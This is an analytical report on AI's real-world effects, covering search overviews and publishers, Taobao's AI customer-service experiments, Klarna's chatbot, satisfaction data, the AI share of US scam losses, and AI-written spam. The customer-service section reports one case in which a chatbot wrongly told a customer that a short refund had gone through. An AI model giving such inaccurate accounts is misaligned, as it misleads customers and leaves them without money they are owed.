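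Publishers can also withhold their material. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and Nature, all of which block Google from using their pages for Gemini. That block doesn't apply to AI Overviews, but sites that use it were less likely to appear there too, and it's unclear why. The UK competition regulator has proposed giving publishers more control over whether overviews can use their content. Agarwal and Sen doubt that opting out would bring back many visitors, because an overview based on other sites could still appear above the links.

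Poorer sources wouldn't necessarily make overviews worse straight away. In the simulation by Yu and colleagues, answers stayed accurate as AI-written articles filled the results, but those articles could still draw on human-written pages. If the sources did get worse, checking overviews against their citations might not reveal it, because an overview that accurately repeats a bad page would pass. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found little relationship between how credible the cited sites were and how well they supported the claims.

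## Customer service when AI replaces or assists staff

Someone who distrusts an AI Overview can scroll past it to the links, but a customer with a missing refund has only one company to ask and may have no other way to reach it if its chatbot can't help. Language models have affected service differently when they advise staff, who still decide what to tell the customer, than when they answer customers directly.

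### AI that advises staff

In the best-known early study, *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that staff giving technical support to businesses resolved about 15% more problems an hour when they had an AI assistant. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review that covers an earlier version of the study with 5,179 staff, reports that newer and less skilled workers gained most. The assistant's suggestions led these workers to write more like skilled colleagues. But average customer satisfaction and resolution rates barely changed, according to Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI in Action*.

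Ni and colleagues ran an experiment on Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 of 5,940 support agents, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. They could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. The other agents worked as before.

Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9% and total chat time by 1.1%. Ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. These averages are small partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the assistant in every chat, instead of none, would raise ratings by 0.184 points.

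The repeat-contact rate, the share of chats after which the customer came back about the same problem, didn't change significantly. Alibaba's rules on what agents could offer stayed the same, so an agent who understood a refund problem sooner had no more power to approve the refund.

The effects varied with the agents' earlier ratings. Among the lowest-rated fifth, access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points. Among the highest-rated fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points and repeat contacts within three days rose by 0.9 percentage points. Everyone in the experiment, including these top agents, had been in the job for less than a year.

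The top agents' chats didn't get significantly longer, but their replies got slower. Agents on Taobao handle several chats at once, and the assistant seems to have led the top agents to switch between chats more often. Ni and colleagues estimate that full use of the assistant would increase these agents' total reply time by 9.0% and the time they spend away in other chats by 26.9%, although the second figure is less certain. Most of the extra repeat contacts came within ten minutes, which is consistent with customers being left waiting mid-conversation.

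The rating changes for the weakest and strongest agents may be exaggerated. Some agents will have landed in the bottom fifth through bad luck and would have recovered anyway. Comparing them with equally low-rated agents who had no assistant should remove this recovery from the estimate. But the average rating of the bottom fifth with the assistant rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98, which is almost exactly the estimated effect of 0.81. Taken at face value, this means low-rated agents without the assistant hardly recovered at all, which would be surprising. The evidence on reply times is less prone to this problem because Ni and colleagues didn't sort the agents by speed.

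### AI that answers customers

A second experiment on Taobao tested an AI system that dealt with customers itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 680,676 chats handled by 647 workers in August 2024. For the last 17 days of the month, 302 workers supervised the AI while it handled standard requests, and they dealt with everything else themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats without it.

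The system identified the customer's problem from their order and earlier chats, asked questions, and then followed the same written procedures as the staff. Alibaba considered only 5.8% of the chats suitable for the system. Both groups of workers received such chats, so Wang and colleagues could compare the AI's service with the staff's on the same kinds of request.

| Effect of deploying the AI | Chats suited to AI | Other chats | All chats |
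|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | −16.8% | −1.8% | −3.2% |
| Repeat contacts within seven days, percentage points | +2.3 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Rating out of 5 | −0.412 | +0.091 | +0.055 (not significant) |

Customers got faster service from the AI but liked it less. Repeat contacts in those chats did not change significantly, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.6 percentage points to a rise of 5.2. When Wang and colleagues grouped the data by hour instead of by day, they found a significant rise of 2.5 points. So the AI may have left somewhat more problems unsolved than staff did. Staff also left many unsolved. Customers came back about the same problem after 43% of all the chats in the study.

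Ratings rose for the chats that staff still handled themselves. Workers with the AI switched away from these chats slightly less often, presumably because they had fewer conversations to run on their own. Pay may also have contributed to the higher ratings. Alibaba paid a quality bonus on these chats but paid for the AI-suited ones by number alone, so workers had a reason to put their effort into the chats they handled themselves.

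The average rating across all chats held up because the AI handled so few of them:

$$0.058 \times (-0.412) + 0.942 \times 0.091 \approx +0.06$$

If both effects stayed the same size as the AI handled more chats, this small gain would shrink, and once the AI handled more than about 18% of chats, the average would be lower than without the AI. But the effects would probably change. Taking half of the chats off staff might help the remaining customers much more than taking one in seventeen.

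### Why help came too late for angry customers

A worker could take over from the AI at any time. Two monitoring programs also alerted staff, one to requests the AI couldn't handle and the other to signs that the customer was frustrated. Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the AI's chats with similar chats that staff had handled alone, based on details such as the type of problem and the tone of the customer's first message.

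| What happened in the AI's chat | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts, percentage points | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 (not significant) | −0.858 |
| A program flagged a request beyond the AI | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 (not significant) | −0.007 (not significant) |
| A worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 (borderline) | −0.524 |
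| A program flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.928 |

The duration figures here differ from the paper's because the paper treats changes in the logarithm of duration as percentages. This makes little difference for small changes, but the paper reports a 48% fall as 64.6%. Converted the same way, the 16.8% in the earlier table becomes 15.5%.

When the AI couldn't handle a request, customers waited longer but were about as satisfied as if a person had helped them from the start. In one transcript, a customer had paid 653 for a product and got back only 598. The AI apologised, then replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. The worker who took over found that a service fee hadn't been refunded and returned the rest, and the customer thanked them.

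Frustrated customers did much worse. A program that detects frustration can trigger a handover to a worker only after the customer has become frustrated. By then the AI had handled 57% of the conversation on average, compared with 35% when the program flagged a request beyond the AI's abilities. The workers who took over also seem to have made less effort. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 in the chats flagged for technical reasons, and were less likely to seek information or take the initiative, though they showed as much empathy as in other chats. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers had given up on conversations that seemed beyond repair, but some may have asked fewer questions because the customer had already answered them.

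An earlier experiment by Zhang and Narayandas, which Wang and colleagues cite, had broadly similar results. AI assistance sped up replies and made some chats more positive, but it did poorly when the company had already let the customer down.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main experiment because the customer's frustration arose during the chat. The matched customers looked similar at the start, but many may have been people who don't anger easily. Part of the 0.928-point gap may therefore reflect differences between the customers rather than the effect of the AI. Alibaba also didn't decide at random when workers should step in. To test whether stepping in earlier works, it could randomly vary how much frustration triggers a request for a worker.

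Angry customers account for only a small part of the fall in ratings. Multiplying each group's fall by its share of chats gives a total of about 0.45 points, of which 0.30 comes from chats the AI finished alone and 0.08 from chats flagged for frustration. Customers whose problems the AI solved without help were apparently no more likely to come back than customers served by staff, but they gave far lower ratings. Wang and colleagues think the AI's communication style is the likely reason.

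### How far the 2024 results apply today

Alibaba built this system in May 2024, and language models have become far more capable since then. Staff had to take over 65% of its chats, mostly because it couldn't handle a request. With a current model, staff should have to take over less often, which should reduce the delays that came with these handovers.

The effect on the ratings is harder to predict. Customers may prefer how a newer model writes, or they may rate it lower simply because they wanted a person. Companies may also respond to better models by giving them harder cases, where a mistake does the customer more harm. However good the model is, it can't give a refund that the company's rules forbid.

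The experiment also compared the AI only with staff who were already available. Customers in both groups had used an older, rule-based chatbot before reaching the AI or a person. A small firm that replaces its night-time answering machine with AI could improve its service even if customers would rate a person higher.

### How deflection can look like success

Alibaba's experiment had a comparison group, but most companies judge a chatbot from a dashboard of their own figures. One common aim is deflection, which means keeping customers from reaching human staff, whether or not their problems are solved. It saves money either way, and it can improve other figures too. Suppose that 1,000 customers contact a company before and after it puts a chatbot in front of its staff:

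| | Staff only | Chatbot first |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who reach staff | 1,000 | 400 |
| Problems solved | 700 | 600 |
| Customers who come back about the same problem | 200 | 150 |
| Customers who give up | 100 | 250 |

The company's dashboard would show 60% fewer customers reaching staff and 25% fewer repeat contacts, even though 100 fewer people got their problem solved. Repeat contacts fell because more people gave up, and someone who gives up looks the same in the records as someone who is satisfied. To tell them apart, the company would have to ask a random sample of customers later whether their problem was solved, or check whether the refund or repair happened.

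Average chat length can mislead because it falls both when the chatbot solves problems faster and when people leave sooner. Staff performance figures may also get worse even if staff work as well as before, because the chatbot takes the easy questions and leaves them the hard ones.

The Swedish payments company Klarna reported figures of this kind after launching a chatbot built with OpenAI. Fortune (2024) relayed the company's claims that the chatbot was handling two-thirds of customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna also said that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25% and that conversations lasted two minutes instead of 11. It expected the chatbot to improve its profit by $40 million that year. Even if accurate, these figures don't show that customers were better served, because the chatbot may have been answering simpler questions or leading people to give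 up.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that Klarna was recruiting so that customers could always reach a person. The admission is somewhat credible because it contradicted years of the company's own publicity. But his quoted remarks include no measure of quality, so they can't show how much it fell.

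The reversal was also partial. Klarna had taken on only two of the new freelance agents at that point, and a spokesperson said it was "very much still AI-first". CX Today's *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* notes that the new agents were to work for Klarna directly instead of through outside contractors, which may have been partly to save money. In June, Siemiatkowski described human service as "always going to be a VIP thing", according to ITPro. By November, Klarna was claiming that its AI did the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025).

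An outside test suggests that the chatbot was limited but not harmful. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer whom Ivanova quotes, found that it accurately repeated the company's help pages and quickly passed the conversation to a person. A chatbot like that mostly just delays the customer by a minute. It does more harm when the company makes it harder to reach a person.

### National satisfaction and complaints

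If AI had made customer service much worse across the economy, we might expect national satisfaction measures to show it. The American Customer Satisfaction Index draws on roughly 200,000 interviews a year about more than 400 companies (ACSI, 2026).

| Quarter | Index, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Late 2019, before the pandemic | 75.2 |
| Mid-2022 | 73.0 |
| Late 2022, when ChatGPT came out | 74.4 |
| Early 2024 | 78.0 |
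| Mid-2026 | 76.1 |

The index rose quickly during the first year or so of generative AI. It has since lost 1.9 points but is still higher than when ChatGPT came out. Neither change is strong evidence about AI's effects. The rise was probably in large part a recovery from the pandemic's shortages and price increases, and the index measures the whole experience of buying and using a product. A help line could get noticeably worse without changing the score if most of the people interviewed hadn't needed it.

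ACSI's index fell by 0.6 points in the second quarter of 2026. ACSI describes this as the second-sharpest fall this century, but its own table shows larger falls of 0.7 points in late 2004 and 0.9 in early 2020. HomePage News' *ACSI* (2026) notes that satisfaction remains fairly high by the standards of the past 25 years.

Complaints are more worrying. They rose by 16% in the first quarter of 2026 and have reached record levels, according to ACSI. Yet customers also became more likely to stay with the same company. ACSI argues that markets have become more concentrated and switching has become harder, so companies can charge more and provide less without losing customers. It doesn't blame AI, but its explanation is compatible with AI playing a part, because a company whose customers can't easily leave risks less by installing a bad chatbot. ACSI sells customer analytics, so it benefits when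 managers worry about satisfaction.

Complaints can also rise without service getting worse, because AI makes them easier to write. Gartner (2026), a research firm, found that customers' use of outside tools such as ChatGPT for customer service problems had nearly doubled in a year. Regulators' complaint records would be a useful check on companies' own figures, but they would need to show whether a chatbot or a person handled the case and whether AI helped write the complaint.

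Gartner's survey also weakens the case that company chatbots caused the recent fall in satisfaction. It found no significant change since 2022 in the share of customers using them, and a large increase in the number of people who had to use them should have shown up in the survey. Existing chatbots could still have got worse, though, and customers may not notice when AI answers the phone or advises staff.

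Outside tools such as ChatGPT could make company help lines look worse while helping customers. If people use these tools to solve their simple problems, only the difficult ones reach the company, so the average call takes longer and is less likely to solve the problem.

Customer satisfaction in some industries has also moved in the opposite direction from the national index. JD Power's *National Banks See Satisfaction Gains Fueled by High Levels of Trust* (2025) reports that satisfaction with the largest US banks rose for a third year running, by 8 points on a 1,000-point scale.

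### What customers say, and who asked them

Surveys find widespread discontent with customer service. *Americans are seeing a decline in customer service*, a survey by Bentley University and Gallup, found that 49% of Americans thought it had got worse over the past year and only 6% thought it had improved. This survey is more credible than most on the subject because the university doesn't sell customer service products. But the question didn't mention AI, and people may have been thinking of prices, staff shortages or long queues.

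Most survey questions about chatbots come from companies with something to sell. CX Dive cites a Verint survey in which more than two-thirds of customers reported a bad experience with a chatbot, and a Five9 survey in which 86% considered empathy and human connection more important than a quick response. Both companies sell call centre software, so a firm unhappy with its current chatbot is a potential customer. The questions are also likely to produce high figures, since anyone who has used several chatbots has probably had at least one bad experience.

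CX Today reports that in a survey of over 7,000 customers by the consultancy Accenture, only 18% felt that technology had improved the service they received. The other 82% did not necessarily think it had made service worse. Consumer Cellular's *Consumer Alert* (2026) uses the phone company's own research to warn that AI could be driving customers away from businesses, some of which presumably compete with Consumer Cellular.

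Gartner sells advice to customer service managers and advises them to rethink standalone chatbots, but its survey is among the more informative because it reports benefits as well as complaints. Of the 3,566 customers it surveyed in February and March 2026, 50% said generative AI made their dealings with companies easier, and 87% considered it essential to be able to reach a person. These answers are consistent, because people can like getting a quick answer to a simple question and still want to reach a person when the AI fails. Customers who were unwilling to use AI most often said that the option of switching to a person might change their minds.

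These surveys are much weaker causal evidence than the Taobao experiments, but they show how much people value having a person available even when they may not need one. Taobao's customers already had that safeguard because a worker supervised every AI chat.

### A right to reach a person

Spain's Law 10/2025 gives customers of many companies a legal right to reach a person. It applies to providers of essential services of any size and to other large companies, which have until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to *Are you a VoIP operator?* from the telecoms blog Sinologic. Sinologic says callers will be entitled to a human agent from the start of the call.

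The law also limits how long companies can keep people waiting. The law firm Garrigues says that companies must answer 95% of requests within three minutes. Clifford Chance's *Customer service under consumer protection law* (2026) says that they must normally resolve complaints within 15 business days, respond to disputes over incorrect charges within five days, and resolve interruptions to essential services within two hours. Without these deadlines, a company could meet the requirement to offer a human agent but make customers wait an hour to reach one.

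Companies must also assess the quality of their service every year, have the results audited and publish them on their websites. If the audits cover whether problems were solved, and not just how quickly someone answered, they could reveal deflection that a company's own dashboard doesn't show. The published figures will start too late to show what service was like before chatbots. Researchers could still survey customers of companies just above and just below the law's size limits, before and after the deadline, to see whether guaranteed access to a person gets more problems solved.

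The right would help most when a chatbot gives a confident wrong answer and the customer has no one else to ask. Ivanova recalls that Air Canada's chatbot once made up a refund policy, and the airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had told the customer. The airline had to pay back $880, but only because the customer pursued the claim, which someone who had lost $20 probably wouldn't have done.

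## Scams: how much of the loss is due to AI

People who send money to criminals often never recover it, whereas a customer misled by a company's chatbot can at least claim against the company. Scam losses are easier to add up than bad search answers because victims report them in dollars, but it is hard to work out how much criminals would have stolen without AI.

### How AI could raise losses

Scam losses are the product of three numbers:

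$$\text{losses} = \text{attempts} \times \text{response rate} \times \text{average loss per victim}$$

Total scam losses equal the number of attempts times the response rate times the average loss. An attempt is an approach that gets past the filters and reaches someone, and the response rate is the share of attempts that end with the person paying. AI could increase attempts by writing to more people in more languages, the response rate by making fake messages and voices more convincing, and the average loss by keeping a conversation going until the victim has paid several times. Because the three numbers multiply, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in losses. If AI raised attempts by 50%, the response rate by 20% and the average loss by 10%, losses would almost double (1.5 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.98).

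AI can also raise losses just by making scams cheaper to run. Suppose a scam needs weeks of friendly conversation, which costs the criminal $50 in wages for each person approached. If one person in 1,000 loses $20,000, the scam brings in an average of $20 per person and isn't worth running. If AI cuts the cost to $5, the scam becomes profitable even if people are no easier to fool.

Replacing workers with AI may save criminals less money in cryptocurrency investment scams, the most costly kind, because many of the workers are barely paid. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, attributes these scams largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour.

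Complaints show the average loss among people who complain and give a rough count of victims. That count is the number of attempts multiplied by the response rate, and complaints can't show how much each contributes. From 2024 to 2025, the number of complaints to the FBI rose by 17% and the average loss per complaint by 7%, which together account for the 26% rise in total losses. In 2024 only 30% of complaints involved a loss, and those losses averaged about $65,000.

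Less is known about the other terms. An AP-NORC poll found that 58% of US adults receive a suspected scam attempt every day, but people can't reliably tell which attempts involved AI. Complaints also don't show what an attempt costs the criminal.

### What the FBI counted

2025 is the first year for which the FBI published a count of AI-related complaints. It counted 22,364, or 2.2% of all complaints. Reported losses from them were $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. Scams in which a caller imitates a relative in distress, sometimes with a cloned voice, get a lot of publicity but accounted for only about $5 million.

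A complaint counts as AI-related if it refers to AI. This definition misses cases where the victim never noticed the AI, such as a fraudulent email written by a language model. It can also include cases where the criminals didn't use AI, such as a fake investment fund that claimed to trade with it. Even when criminals did use AI, they might have stolen the same money without it.

Age differences suggest that the count of complaints mentioning AI may depend partly on what victims notice. AI was mentioned in 1.6% of complaints from people aged 60 or over, compared with 2.4% of all other complaints. Older people may be less likely to recognise AI, but criminals may also use it less often against them.

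The FBI points out that total losses to investment scams were far higher than the $632 million linked to AI, and says this shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap doesn't show it, because there would be the same gap if most investment scams didn't use AI.

The fastest-growing scams don't have the most mentions of AI. We would expect them to if AI were driving the growth in fraud and victims usually noticed it. The table combines the FBI's figures with growth rates from the July 2026 update of *The Scam Economy* (2026), a report by the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups.

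| Type of scam | Rise in losses, 2024 to 2025 | Share of 2025 losses that was AI-related | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI-related complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government impersonation | 97% | 0.9% | $24,600 | $27,200 |
| Tech support | 46% | 0.9% | $44,700 | $33,900 |
| Romance and other trust scams | 38% | 2.0% | $40,100 | $30,400 |
| Investment | 32% | 7.3% | $118,500 | $145,100 |
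| Business email compromise | 10% | 1.0% | $123,000 | $224,100 |

Losses to government impersonation almost doubled, but less than 1% of them were recorded as AI-related. Criminals may have used AI in many more of these cases without the victims noticing, but these figures provide no evidence that they did.

AI-related complaints also don't consistently involve larger losses. Their average loss is about $40,000, nearly twice the $20,700 average for all complaints, mostly because so many of them are about investments, where losses are high anyway. Within a single type of complaint, the AI-related average is sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The figure for business email compromise comes from only 135 complaints, so a few large thefts could explain it.

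### Scaling up for unreported losses

Most victims don't complain to the FBI, so true losses are higher than reported ones. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that AI-related losses in 2025 were really $6.3 billion. It assumes that victims report 14% of losses, and 1 / 0.14 is about 7.1:

$$\$893 \text{ million} \times 7.1 \approx \$6.3 \text{ billion}$$

Multiplying the $20.9 billion total by the same factor gives $148.2 billion, so AI's share is still 4.3%. In a press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the federation says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". But the $148.2 billion already includes that money, because the FBI applies its AI label to complaints it also counts under other headings.

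The 14% comes from a national survey of 51,200 adults described in *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021). It is the share of fraud victims who told the police, but the federation applies it to the money lost. In this survey, victims who lost more were more likely to report it. Those who went to the police had lost $3,440 on average, and the rest had lost $700. The 14% who reported therefore accounted for $1.46 billion of the $3.25 billion lost, or 45%. Dividing reported losses by 45% instead of 14% gives a multiplier of 2.2 and AI-related losses of about $2 billion.

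In the original March edition, the Consumer Federation of America acknowledges that victims of larger frauds may report them more often, but says no established national estimate measures the difference. It also lists other reporting rates, which produce very different totals.

| Assumption about what the FBI sees | Multiplier | AI-related losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All losses | 1 | $0.9 billion |
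| 45% of losses, the share of money in the 2017 survey | 2.2 | $2.0 billion |
| 26%, the share of people who lost money online and told the police, in a 2025 Pew survey | 3.8 | $3.4 billion |
| 14%, the share of victims in the 2017 survey | 7.1 | $6.3 billion |
| 10%, the low end of an estimate by the complaint centre's director | 10 | $8.9 billion |

The 45% isn't a reliable basis either. The 2017 survey covered only fraud against individuals, and it found ten or fewer victims of investment fraud, the type that dominates the AI-related losses. Telling the police is also different from filing a complaint with the FBI, and only 10% of victims in Morgan's report had contacted any federal consumer agency, a category that included the FBI's complaint centre.

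A different method produces an equally uncertain estimate. A report to Congress by the FTC (2025), the US consumer protection agency, draws on research that compared lists of known victims from nine of the FTC's court cases with the complaints the agency had received. Only 2.0% of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, compared with 6.7% in cases where it was higher. No case had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so the research provides little evidence about the large losses that make up most of the total. For people aged 60 or over, the FTC estimates true losses in 2024 at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, or roughly 4 to 34 times the $2.4 billion they reported.

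All of these calculations also apply the same reporting rate to AI-related scams as to others. If larger losses are more likely to be reported to the FBI, the multiplier for AI-related scams should probably be lower than average, because their typical reported loss is higher.

### Growth before and after ChatGPT

Reported scam losses have doubled since 2022, which is consistent with the Consumer Federation of America's claim that "AI is supercharging these scams". But losses were growing faster before 2022.

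| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

Almost all of 2022 came before ChatGPT's release. How much of the later growth looks unusual depends on what would have happened without AI:

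- If losses had kept growing at the *percentage* rate of 2020 to 2022, they would have reached about $40 billion in 2025, nearly twice the actual figure.
- If they had kept growing by the same number of *dollars* a year, they would have reached $19.5 billion. The actual figure is $1.4 billion higher, a difference of 7%.
- If they had stopped growing in 2022, they would have stayed at $10.3 billion. All of the later increase, about half of the 2025 total, would then need another explanation.

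The third assumption is hard to defend, since losses had already grown by more than 30% a year between 2015 and 2020. The first is also doubtful, because the pandemic may have pushed losses up unusually fast in 2020 and 2021. In that case, growth would have slowed afterwards anyway, and AI could have kept it from slowing further.

Cryptocurrency is a competing explanation. Losses in complaints involving cryptocurrency were $11.4 billion in 2025, more than half of all reported losses, and their growth accounts for nearly half of the total increase since 2024. The effects of AI and cryptocurrency are also hard to separate, because 74% of AI-related losses also involved cryptocurrency. A criminal might use a chatbot to win someone's trust and cryptocurrency to take the money, and the theft might have failed if either had been missing.

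In the FTC's data for people aged 60 or over, the average loss is the term in the formula that grew most. Reported losses quadrupled between 2020 and 2024, but the number of reports with a loss rose by only 59%, so the average loss must have risen to about 2.5 times its 2020 level. In 2024, losses of more than $100,000 made up 5% of these reports and 68% of the money lost. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* quotes an FTC official who gives a similar explanation for the rise among consumers of all ages.

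AI could contribute to very large losses by helping criminals keep up a deception for months, but so could easier ways of moving money. Older people's reported losses through cryptocurrency rose more than twentyfold over the same four years, and those through bank transfers rose more than eightfold. Losses to scams that began on social media rose almost ninefold, so criminals may also have become better at finding wealthy victims.

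Complaint totals can rise simply because more people learn where to complain. Surveys of the general population avoid this problem because they also count fraud that people didn't report. A 2017 survey found that 1.25% of US adults had been victims of personal financial fraud in the previous year. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America still described it as the most recent nationally representative measure of how often people report fraud, so it can't show what changed after 2022. Repeating it with the same questions would help measure that change.

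Banks' records would also be more complete than complaints to the police. In the 2017 survey, 31% of victims told their bank, card company or other payment provider, more than twice the share who told the police. A bank can see when a customer made each payment and where the money went, but it may know no more than the customer about whether AI was involved.

### What persuasion experiments can show

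Experiments can measure whether AI is more persuasive than people, which is relevant to the response rate. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more relevant here because people gave their own money.

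This doesn't necessarily mean that AI triples fraud losses. Study participants have already agreed to a conversation, whereas most people who receive a message from a stranger ignore it or never see it. Donating to a good cause also differs from moving savings to an unfamiliar account, a transfer that a bank or a relative may question.

The overall effect also depends on how often criminals use AI. If AI triples the share of people who pay, but criminals use it in only 10% of their conversations, the number of victims rises by 20%, because the other 90% of conversations are unchanged (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2). The increase would be smaller still if criminals used AI mainly on people a skilled human fraudster would have persuaded anyway.

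Phishing tests that count only clicks are even further from measuring losses. Phishing uses fake messages to trick people into giving away passwords or card details, but a click costs nothing until a criminal uses those details and the bank fails to stop the payment. Phishing and similar impersonation messages led to 191,561 complaints to the FBI in 2025, more than any other crime, but the average loss was about $1,100. If AI doubled the number of clicks, and the extra clicks were as likely to lead to theft, it would add about $216 million, or 1%, to total reported losses. Phishing can also be the first step in a crime that the FBI counts under another heading, so its full cost is higher.

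These experiments are better evidence of AI's potential for scams than of the losses it has already caused. If AI can raise more money than trained professionals, it could plausibly outperform many of the people who now run scams. But criminals still have to adopt it, and by then people may have become more suspicious of strangers online.

### AI that prevents fraud

Banks and online platforms also use automated systems to stop fraud, so the FBI's totals show what criminals stole despite these defences. Blocked fraud is hard to count, because a payment that never goes through doesn't lead to a complaint about a loss. Money that investigators recover is easier to count. According to the FTC, an FBI team and its partner banks froze $469 million of the $651.5 million that victims reported losing in 2,651 cases in 2024, or 72%. But this process starts after the victim has paid and relies on people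 reporting the fraud quickly, so the result can't be credited to AI.

The benefit of automated detection also depends on how a company uses it. The Consumer Federation of America summarises a Reuters investigation of internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta automatically banned an advertiser only if its systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or higher. An advertiser at 90% could therefore stay, sometimes paying more for its advertisements. A more accurate detector won't fully solve the problem if the company has a reason to keep the threshold high.

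Meta appears to have had a financial reason to tolerate scam advertisements. It projected in internal documents that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta says the true share was lower but hasn't given its own figure. One memo barred the team that vets advertisers from taking action that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue. The federation is suing Meta over scam advertisements, so it isn't a neutral party, although the documents are Meta's own.

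To measure what AI adds, a bank could run an old and a new detection system on the same payments and count the fraud that only the new one catches. It would also need to count the legitimate payments that only the new one blocks, because wrongly blocking a payment to a builder, for example, also harms the customer.

### A range for AI's share

AI's share of reported losses depends on two unknowns: how much larger the losses involving AI really were than the FBI's $893 million, and how much of those losses would not have happened without AI.

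| Losses involving AI, compared with the FBI's count | Part of those losses that AI added | AI's share of all reported losses in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | A quarter | 1% | $0.2 billion |
| Twice as large | Half | 4% | $0.9 billion |
| Five times as large | Half | 11% | $2.2 billion |
| Five times as large | All | 21% | $4.5 billion |

No study has measured either number, so these combinations are judgments. The trend in total losses is a rough check on the high ones. An AI share of 21% is plausible, since it implies that losses without AI would have grown by about 17% a year after 2022, instead of 27%. If losses involving AI were ten times the FBI's count and AI added all of them, its share would be 43%, and losses without it would have grown by only 5% a year. Such a sudden slowdown from 49% growth in 2022 seems unlikely without some other cause.

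A defensible estimate is therefore that AI caused between about 1% and 20% of reported US scam losses in 2025. The true share is probably in the lower half of that range, because 20% would be right only if victims failed to recognize AI's involvement in four-fifths of the losses where it was used, and if none of the losses involving AI would have happened without it. Including unreported fraud would raise the dollar amounts, but it would change the percentages only if victims of AI-assisted scams report them at a different rate from other victims. The share could be higher in 2026, since criminals now have access to more capable models.

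## Spam and floods of AI-written submissions

Most unwanted messages take a moment of people's attention rather than their money, or nothing if a filter stops them. So whether AI has made spam worse for ordinary people depends on how many messages get through, which the best-known statistic on AI and spam doesn't measure.

### Sent, caught, delivered, opened

Researchers can count spam when someone sends it, when a filter catches it, when it reaches an inbox, or when the recipient opens it or clicks a link. The security company Kaspersky (2026), which counts at an early stage, reports that spam made up 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025. Filters presumably stopped most of this spam.

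The best study of how much malicious email is AI-written covers only emails that were caught. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (2025), Hao, Tran and colleagues analysed hundreds of thousands of emails that the security company Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. They ran three AI-text detectors on these emails, and measured the detectors' false alarms on emails from before ChatGPT's release and their misses on AI emails the researchers generated.

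All three detectors found a steady rise in AI-written email after ChatGPT's release. By April 2025, AI wrote at least about 51% of ordinary spam, according to the most precise detector, but only about 14% of business email compromise messages, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee for a wire transfer. These frauds depend on choosing the right target and making a believable request, so the ability to generate text easily probably helps less.

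Spammers seem to use AI mainly to fix their English and to produce many versions of the same message. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that the AI emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes, but were no more urgent than human-written ones. Shein's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, doesn't find the 51% figure worrying as long as the spam remains text-based.

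Barracuda's title is misleading because the study covered mail the company had caught, not mail in people's inboxes. OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, overstates the result further. The data came from one company, and most of the recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken. The 14% figure also contradicts the title's claim about malicious email in general.

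We can't tell from a 51% share among caught messages whether more spam reaches the inbox, less, or the same amount. Suppose spammers send someone 1,000 emails a month, and before AI the filter caught 98% of them and let 20 through.

| After spammers adopt AI | Caught | AI share of caught spam | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter catches 98% of all spam | 980 | 51% | 20 |
| It catches 98% of human spam but 95% of AI spam | 964 | 51% | 36 |
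| It improves and catches 99% of all spam | 990 | 51% | 10 |

In the middle row, AI wrote about 73% of the delivered spam, because the filter is worse at stopping it.

### What gets through

Public figures on delivered spam are scarce. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* tested 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o on three email services. Yahoo blocked 90% of them, while Gmail and Outlook, two of the largest services, let most through, according to Teesside University. The test included no human-written emails, so it can't show that the services would have blocked more of those.

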